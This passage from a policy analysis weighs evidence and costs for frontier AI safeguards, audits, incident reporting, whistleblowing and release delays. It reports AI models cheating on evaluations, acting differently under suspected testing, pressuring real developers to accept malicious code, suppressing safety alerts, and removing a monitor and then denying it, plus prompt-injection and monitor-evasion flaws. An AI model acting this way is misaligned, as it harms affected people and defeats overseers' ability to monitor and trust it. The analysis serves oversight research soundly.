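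Open models also limit what classifiers on hosted models can achieve. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was a sign that China might be catching up, and that Chinese companies tend to release their models' weights. If these trends continue, a dangerous skill that only hosted models have this year could be available without screening next year. Classifiers would then delay unscreened access to each new skill by perhaps about a year. That delay could be valuable if governments used it to prepare, for instance by improving their defences against new diseases.

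### What the *International AI Safety Report* concludes

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, concludes in its November 2025 update that the overall effectiveness of current safeguards "remains uncertain". Developers release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. The full report of February 2026 largely agrees. It calls content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but says there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI. The two documents share a chair and lead writers, so the second should not count as independent confirmation of the first.

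The update also reports that attackers who get ten attempts succeed about half the time with "prompt injection", which uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore make a safeguard look stronger than it is in practice, where attackers can keep trying. The developer can limit repeated attempts by detecting them and closing the account.

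Both documents recommend combining safeguards, but the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail against the same attacks. Suppose one safeguard stops 95% of attacks and another stops 90%. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. If every attack that beats the stronger one also beats the weaker one, 5% get past both, and the weaker safeguard adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and classifier were more independent than those of a pair of classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

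| Safeguard | Effect | Cost | Strength of evidence | Risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Over 95% of test jailbreaks refused, against 14% without; some expert attacks succeed almost every time | 23.7% more computing in 2025, probably about 1% for the newest design; 0.05% of requests refused | Moderate: large tests with people, but mostly by one developer | Misuse of hosted models, especially by novices |
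| Filtering of training data | Scores close to guessing on some tests of hazardous biology; withstands 300 million tokens of retraining | Under 1% of training computing, plus some lost knowledge | Moderate for small models, weak for frontier models | Misuse of hosted, stolen or openly released models |
| Weight security | Unknown | No published figure; large investment and slower research | Weak: expert judgement and practice in other fields | Theft of closed models by criminals, staff or states |

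## What is known about audits, risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection?

The experts surveyed in 2024 put audits, risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among their eight priority measures. Unlike a classifier, which can block a dangerous answer, these four measures can only help people learn about problems. They prevent harm only if someone notices a problem and reports it honestly, the report reaches a person with the power to act, and that person takes effective action.

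If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only 41% of the time. Because most research on frontier AI covers the first step, much of the evidence on the later steps comes from other industries.

### What pre-release risk assessments measure

In a pre-release risk assessment, a developer tests a model, estimates how much harm it could do in use, and delays the release or adds safeguards if the estimate is too high. Some tests measure whether a model can do something, such as break into a simulated network, and others measure how it tends to behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's recent behavioural tests, including tests of whether models get around restrictions, hide obstacles from users or expose sensitive data.

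A model that cheats on a capability test can seem more skilled than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. On its cybersecurity tasks, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked systems outside the task. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

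A risk assessment can also produce a score without settling what decision should follow. In Anthropic's assessment of biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the new model did not cross its next risk threshold. The commentator Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects that it is unclear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without a pass mark fixed in advance, the decision is left to a company that wants to release its product.

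### Do the tests predict what happens after release?

OpenAI checked some of its own forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5 models, including banned sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. One of OpenAI's usual tests reuses prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, this test predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as a coin toss would.

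The researchers then tried a more realistic method, called "simulated deployment". They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast. This method got the direction right in 12 of the same 13 cases, and its forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

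It still did not predict exact rates well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, partly because many rates barely changed. Its worst forecast was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2.

Rare behaviour is a bigger problem for a shortlist aimed at catastrophes. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. At 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 3,000 times daily. Simulated deployment therefore works well for forecasting common faults, but developers still need adversarial tests to look for rare and severe ones.

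### When a model suspects that it is being tested

A test also predicts less if the model recognises it and acts differently than it would in normal use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

The 96% figure does not measure how often the suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic comes closer to measuring this with tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether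 the model behaves better or worse as a result, or by how much.

In one comparison, OpenAI found that models behaved worse in a safety test than in real use, the opposite of the usual fear. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

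The explanation seems to be how the models interpreted the test. When a model correctly identified the objective in its reasoning as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it instead identified the objective as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because ignoring the warning then looked like the right answer. In another experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told models that they were being evaluated. This alone made no significant difference, but telling them the correct or incorrect objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

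The sample was small, and the match between tests and real cases was only approximate. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in use, so such a test can still help compare models. It is much less useful for estimating how often a model will misbehave, because the estimate can be too high or too low.

These models were apparently misreading the test, and a model that deliberately hid its aims would be harder to catch. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies this risk, argues that if models are good enough at evading detection, a clean alignment assessment is little evidence that they are aligned. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. According to an Anthropic document quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no serious misalignment, but the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could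 learn much without substantial further experiments.

Better tests can help for a while. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. But OpenAI warns that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A law that required a particular test could therefore keep requiring it after it had stopped working.

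### Four levels of audit

A third-party auditor reports any faults or false claims and relies on the developer, a regulator or customers to respond. The auditor can miss a fault because of limited access, or find it and keep quiet to please the client. The developer can also ignore the report.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that show how much confidence an audit deserves:

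| Level | Duration | Access | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
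| 3, high | Several years | All models' internals, training data, any decision or relevant member of staff | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

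The proposal recommends level one for frontier AI generally and level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 only level one was achievable, and levels three and four still needed research. An audit at level one or two assumes that the company is not trying to deceive the auditor.

Even an accurate audit can give the wrong impression of a company. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well protected, while staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

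The "can find" and "can miss" columns are expert judgements, and several of the experts work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Nobody has measured detection rates for the four levels. Researchers could do so by planting known faults in a developer's systems and counting how many auditors find at each level.

### What outsiders have found

A 2026 pilot review at OpenAI provides direct evidence that outsiders can find real problems. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company to test how it monitors its own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions,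 and a possible way for coding agents to bypass security restrictions and use all of a user's permissions.

They also estimated that only 75 to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. Testing the models alone would not have revealed that gap. Two people found all this in three weeks, which suggests that access to the company's systems matters at least as much as the length of an audit.

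The later steps, disclosure and follow-up, were weaker. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had similar success in 2025, when they found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker. But when the testers combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate users on websites the users had logged into.

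An outsider can also reach a different conclusion from the company's. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic did not treat Mythos 5.2 as crossing its threshold for models that accelerate research, but Zvi argues that it should have, given this estimate. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, so it does not settle whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, but without it outsiders would have had only Anthropic's judgement.

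These cases show that audits find faults, but not how many of those faults the companies would have found anyway or how much harm the repairs prevented.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59% did.

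The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so the auditors did not depend on the plants for work. Other inspectors repeated some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

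This is unusually strong evidence, because it links a change in auditing to a fall in harm. But the trial changed how auditors were paid, how they were chosen and how their work was checked all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so AI auditors have to use more judgement. That gives them more room to favour a client and makes their work harder to check.

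Financial auditing shows that rules on independence do not guarantee good work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors, found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, and waiting periods before people move between developers and audit firms. They would ban developers from paying their auditors, but only at level three and above. The Gujarat results are a reason to change who pays at the lower levels too.

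### Incident reporting in 2026

An incident report can help the company involved fix the cause and help other companies fix the same weakness before it hurts anyone. Both benefits depend on someone noticing the incident and reporting it while the information is still useful.

AISI's accident is an example of the chain working quickly. In July 2026, AISI was testing models' hacking skills with internet access and without some safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used a fake reviewer and emails to press the developers to accept it.

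The developer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI noticed the activity when its security monitoring flagged a connection through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI published a report on 4 August, a week after the tests ended. It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts and began adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside Anthropic's separate analysis.

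According to the report, the agent's reasoning included the conclusion that GitHub, the website hosting the code, was probably real, but the agent apparently treated the developers as part of the exercise. A model that treats its situation as a test may therefore take risks with real people, and testers would not learn this from a pass rate alone.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the systems that watch for misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how one agent, told not to post on the messaging service Slack, also suppressed safety alerts. The monitor kept recording, but no human received a warning. The other agent removed a monitor while copying code and then denied doing so. Neither case was rated severe enough to page OpenAI's security team immediately.

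OpenAI afterwards changed its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable this monitoring. This change is direct evidence that investigating an incident can lead to a new safeguard, though OpenAI might have made it even without disclosing the incident publicly. The cases also show why incident counts are unreliable. If an agent switches off its monitor, the company may record fewer incidents while the danger rises.

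Companies have also waited much longer to inform the people affected. Information Age reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. During such a delay, a health department cannot act to limit the damage. AISI publicly disclosed its accident after a week, so a delay of months is hard to justify on technical grounds alone.

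Serious incidents can also lead companies to do more than fix software. The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость* reports that OpenAI paused training new models in late September after a series of incidents with its agents. It is unclear whether public disclosure influenced that decision.

### Do reports reduce accidents in aviation?

The best-known example of a warning that did not reach everyone who needed it comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner that had been cleared to approach Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

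The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports and warns the industry about hazards. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

This system almost certainly prevents some accidents, because it passes on the kind of warning that TWA's pilots lacked. Nobody knows how many, since there is no comparable group of airlines without it. The number of reports does not show how many either, because it may rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when pilots become more willing to report.

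An incident reporting system for AI might achieve less than aviation's. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so one crew can often learn from another's mistake. AI developers use different models and treat many details as trade secrets. But they share some weaknesses, such as agents that can turn off their own monitoring, and a neutral body could describe these without revealing the secrets.

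### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know about a problem that the company hides from its auditors. Whistleblower protection is meant to encourage them to report it by stopping the company from firing or otherwise punishing them. This protection does nothing if staff do not trust it, or if the person who receives the report cannot investigate.

Research on corporate fraud suggests that insiders find many frauds that auditors miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US financial regulator. A 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found a wider gap. Tips, about half of them from employees, uncovered 43% of frauds, while external audits uncovered 3%. Most cases in the survey were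 theft by staff, which financial audits are not mainly designed to find.

Financial rewards appear to encourage whistleblowing strongly. In US health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14% in other industries. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, estimate that a 2010 US law cut accounting fraud by 12 to 22% at companies that it newly exposed to whistleblowers. The law combined stronger protection with rewards, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of protection.

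Protection alone has a poorer record. Of the employees named in the fraud study, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. A 2002 US law had promised such people a remedy. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) found that in the law's first three years, only 3.6% of those who complained of retaliation won at the first stage. Some complaints were probably weak, but a rate that low would discourage an employee with a good one.

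There are no comparable figures for AI companies. Unlike fraud, releasing a dangerous AI model may break no law, in which case a rule that protects only reports of lawbreaking would not cover an employee who warns about the release. AI staff also have a lot to lose by speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice.

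Whistleblower protection probably adds most where audits are shallow. Auditors at the first two assurance levels cannot be expected to catch a company that deliberately deceives them, but an employee who took part in the deception might report it. Brundage and colleagues therefore list protected reporting channels and rewards as ways to detect missing information.

### Grading the evidence

The grades below separate evidence that a measure uncovers problems from evidence that it reduces harm. Evidence is "direct" if it comes from frontier AI and "borrowed" if it comes from another sector.

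| Measure | Uncovers problems | Reduces harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release risk assessment | Direct: useful for common faults, weak for rare ones and for models that recognise tests | Expert opinion only |
| Third-party audits | Direct: a few cases, with good access | Borrowed: a randomised trial in which plants cut pollution |
| Incident reporting | Direct: several cases in 2026 | Borrowed: a convincing mechanism in aviation, but no measured effect; direct evidence only that companies added safeguards |
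| Whistleblower protection | Borrowed: employees exposed 17% of large US frauds | Borrowed: 12 to 22% less accounting fraud, from protection and rewards together |

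## What do the measures cost, and can they be ranked by value for money?

Developers pay for staff, outside assessors and computing to carry out safety measures. They also lose sales when a measure delays a new model or makes it less useful. Most of these costs have no published estimate. The few available figures suggest that paperwork is very cheap for a frontier developer and that delay can be expensive.

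### Official estimates

California's official costing of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, covers the state's own spending but not developers' costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. The committee was assessing an earlier version of the bill that included yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the audits before passing the bill.

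Closer supervision would cost more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a state AI safety commission, proposed in a ballot initiative, to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The commission would certify developers every year and could delay some increases in their systems' capabilities. Developers would pay for it, partly through an annual charge of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. For a company with $1 billion of sales in the state, that charge would be at most $5 million. The office did not estimate how much a delay would cost a developer.

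The European Commission estimated companies' costs in its 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, but only for "high-risk" applications, such as software that screens job applicants. It expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a system priced at about €170,000. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, and there seems to be no official estimate for those. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thought that big companies should have little trouble with the provisions on the riskiest models, with one exception. His opinion is informed, but he did not estimate what the provisions would cost.

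### Staff and fees

The closest thing to a cost estimate for New York's RAISE Act comes from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used language models to read the act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly the work of one full-time employee.

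At an assumed $200 an hour, the estimated compliance time would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The higher estimate is less than 0.005% of those expenses. If the language models' estimates were ten times too low, compliance would still cost less than 0.05%.

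An error of that size is possible. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and cites a California rule on risk assessments, for which two language models projected 400 to 580 hours in the first year, while the official estimate was 120. Neither figure comes from companies' records, so the gap does not show which is wrong.

New York has also rewritten the RAISE Act since AEI made its estimate. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act copies California's requirements for a published safety framework and has a similar rule for reports on new models. A developer that already complies in California can reuse most of that work, so the New York law should add much less work than a full-time job.

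Only this added cost counts against a new duty. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) takes the same approach to the added cost of evaluations, documentation and quality management under a draft of the AI Act. If a developer already tests its models for dangerous abilities, a law that requires the tests costs it little. The law also prevents little extra harm there, unless the developer would otherwise have stopped testing.

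Audits of frontier developers seem to have no published prices. The 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring took two outside researchers three weeks, or about 240 hours in total. At an assumed $500 an hour, their time would cost $120,000. OpenAI's staff also had to help the researchers and fix the flaws they found, which may well have cost more. A multi-year audit of a whole company would cost far more.

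### Computing

Computing is a larger expense, though not for every measure. The newest classifiers probably add only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. Safety research takes much more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how they divide their computing power. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports the first results. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%.

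The 6% is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. The figure also measures only computing power, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

Anthropic has not published a dollar figure for the 6%, so any estimate requires a guess. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, but this includes the cost of running models for customers. If half of the total went to research, 6% of that half would be about $220 million. According to Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*, the prospectus calls Anthropic's safety programmes "resource-intensive" but does not state what the company spends on safety research. Much of this research is voluntary work that no shortlist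 would require.

When chips are scarce, their price understates the cost of using them for safety research, because the developer has to take computing power away from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the two main options. The developer can serve its customers less, which doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, or do less capability research, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Cutting today's service is cheaper if better models would be worth a great deal to customers. If they would be worth less, it makes sense to take computing power from capability research too.

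In Gan's baseline, early safety research paid for by customers cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both starting chances are assumptions, so the results illustrate a trade-off and are not forecasts.

### What a six-week delay costs

In a recent example of a delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. No incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company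 would extend the delay if necessary.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He does not put a price on the delay, but a rough estimate is possible. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $7.75 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models during the delay, so it loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought.

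If the new model would raise revenue by 10% and its release slips by the full six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $775 million of revenue. At its adjusted operating margin of 11%, the lost profit would be about $85 million. If the extra sales cost almost nothing to serve, the lost profit would be closer to the full $775 million. Neither profit figure includes losses from customers who switch permanently to a competitor.

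The stock market's reaction does not help narrow this range. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the company that same day, so index funds had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

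Tech Trenches also objects, fairly, that outsiders cannot verify the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The best evidence for the delay is that Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned one of "more than a month", and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

As with weight security, a delay hurts a company more if it acts alone. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that delayed all of them equally would remove most of this disadvantage, but customers would still wait longer for better models, and developers beyond the law's reach would have time to catch up. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that size.

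Legislators should therefore count the cost to society, which can be higher or lower than the cost to one company. They will need that figure if they take up Amodei's proposals. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Neither wait has a published cost estimate.

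### Comparing costs with benefits

To compare a measure's cost with the harm it prevents, both have to be in dollars. A simple formula is:

net benefit = annual chance of disaster × loss × share of risk removed − cost

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. Measure A removes 30% of the risk and costs $50 million a year. Measure B would also remove 30% on its own, but costs $150 million a year.

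Both measures are worthwhile on their own, but whether B is still worthwhile once A is in place depends on how much they overlap. If B mostly catches problems that A already catches, it might remove only another 10 percentage points of the original risk. If the two work independently, B removes 30% of the 70% that A leaves, or 21 points.

| Measure | Harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Net benefit |
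|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $300 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| B alone | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| B added to A, with heavy overlap | $100 million | $150 million | −$50 million |
| B added to A, independent | $210 million | $150 million | $60 million |

Adding the separate net benefits of A and B gives $400 million. The true net benefit of requiring both is $310 million if the measures are independent and $200 million if they overlap heavily. In the second case, a government would do better to require A alone.

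Measures can also be worth more in combination. For example, incident reports and a regulator with the power to act on them may each achieve little without the other, so a list based on separate scores could leave out both.

It is therefore better to score combinations of measures. Eight measures can form 256 combinations, including the one with no measures, and analysts could score them all. Twenty can form more than a million, so analysts would have to discard the weak candidates first or, as in the analysis for WHO's 2017 list, add measures one at a time, starting with the best value.

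If the chance of disaster is 0.1% a year, the expected loss falls to $100 million. Measure A then costs $50 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth the money either.

The ranking would not change, however. When all the measures address the same disaster, its chance and size scale every benefit equally. A costs $1.7 million for each percentage point of risk it removes. B costs $7.1 million per point if it is independent of A and $15 million if it overlaps heavily, so A comes first in every case. The chance and size of the disaster only determine how much a point is worth, and so which measures are worth their cost. At a 1% chance, a point is worth $10 million, which serves as a cutoff in the same way as WHO's threshold of I$100 per healthy year.

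This no longer holds when measures address different disasters. Whether weight security ranks above incident reporting can then depend on how likely model theft is compared with an accident. The formula also fails for human extinction, because there is no agreed way to price it.

### Break-even values

Nobody knows most of these inputs well, so it is more useful to report the break-even chance of disaster, above which a measure is worth its cost. This is the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the disaster were certain. For A, it is $50 million ÷ ($100 billion × 0.3), or about 0.17% a year. Two legislators who put the chance at 0.5% and 5% can therefore agree to require A. For B, added to A, the break-even chance is 0.7% if the measures are independent and 1.5% if they overlap heavily. Both figures fall between the legislators' estimates, so they would disagree about B.

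The same method works for the other inputs. At a 1% chance, A has to remove at least 5% of the risk, so it would pass even if it were only a fifth as effective as expected. B has to add at least 15 points to what A removes. It adds 10 points in the overlapping case and 21 in the independent one, so the useful thing to measure next is how much the two measures overlap.

Analysts should also vary all the inputs at once, since several could be wrong in the same direction. They can draw each input at random from its plausible range, repeat this thousands of times and count how often each measure passes.

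Break-even values can also be worked out for some real measures, using the rough costs above. Assume that one developer's models cause an expected loss of $1 billion a year:

| Measure | Rough cost | Share of one year's risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week outside review, researchers' time only | $120,000 | 0.01% |
| Paperwork under the original RAISE Act, first year | $562,000 | 0.06% |
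| Six-week delay, low estimate | $85 million | 8.5% |
| Six-week delay, high estimate | $775 million | 78% |

The paperwork would pay for itself if it prevented one disaster in about 1,800. The delay would need a much larger effect to break even, and no one has measured how much risk six weeks of extra security and alignment work removes. Its benefits might last longer than a year, though. If they lasted three years, the share of risk it would need to remove each year would fall to about 3% on the low estimate and 26% on the high one.

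Cheap measures can also lead to expensive ones. If an outside review finds a serious flaw, the developer may have to delay a release, but the table includes only the cost of the researchers' time. The cost of the delay should be included too, even if the delay is well worth it.

### What 272 experts expect

The MIT Delphi study is the largest recent source of estimates for the chance of disaster. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts split 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

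The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures specifically for AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. These are the average chances of a catastrophe for some of the 24 risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
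|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts therefore expected sensible efforts to remove roughly half of these risks. They still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

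These chances are much higher than the 1% a year in the invented example. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year if it stays constant, so the expected loss from a $100 billion disaster would be $4.7 billion a year. Measure B would then be worth requiring even if it overlapped heavily with A, because its extra 10 points would prevent $470 million of harm for $150 million.

The true chances may be much lower. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". However, a tenfold difference can change the decision. At 0.47% a year, A would still pass, but B would fail as an addition to A, even if the two were independent.

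The size of the loss is just as uncertain. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the 1 million deaths that the study classes as "catastrophic" equal a loss of about $13 trillion, 130 times its financial threshold for the same level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

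The risks can't be added up to give a total either, because they overlap. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A catastrophic cyberattack caused by a developer's rushed release could therefore be counted at least twice.

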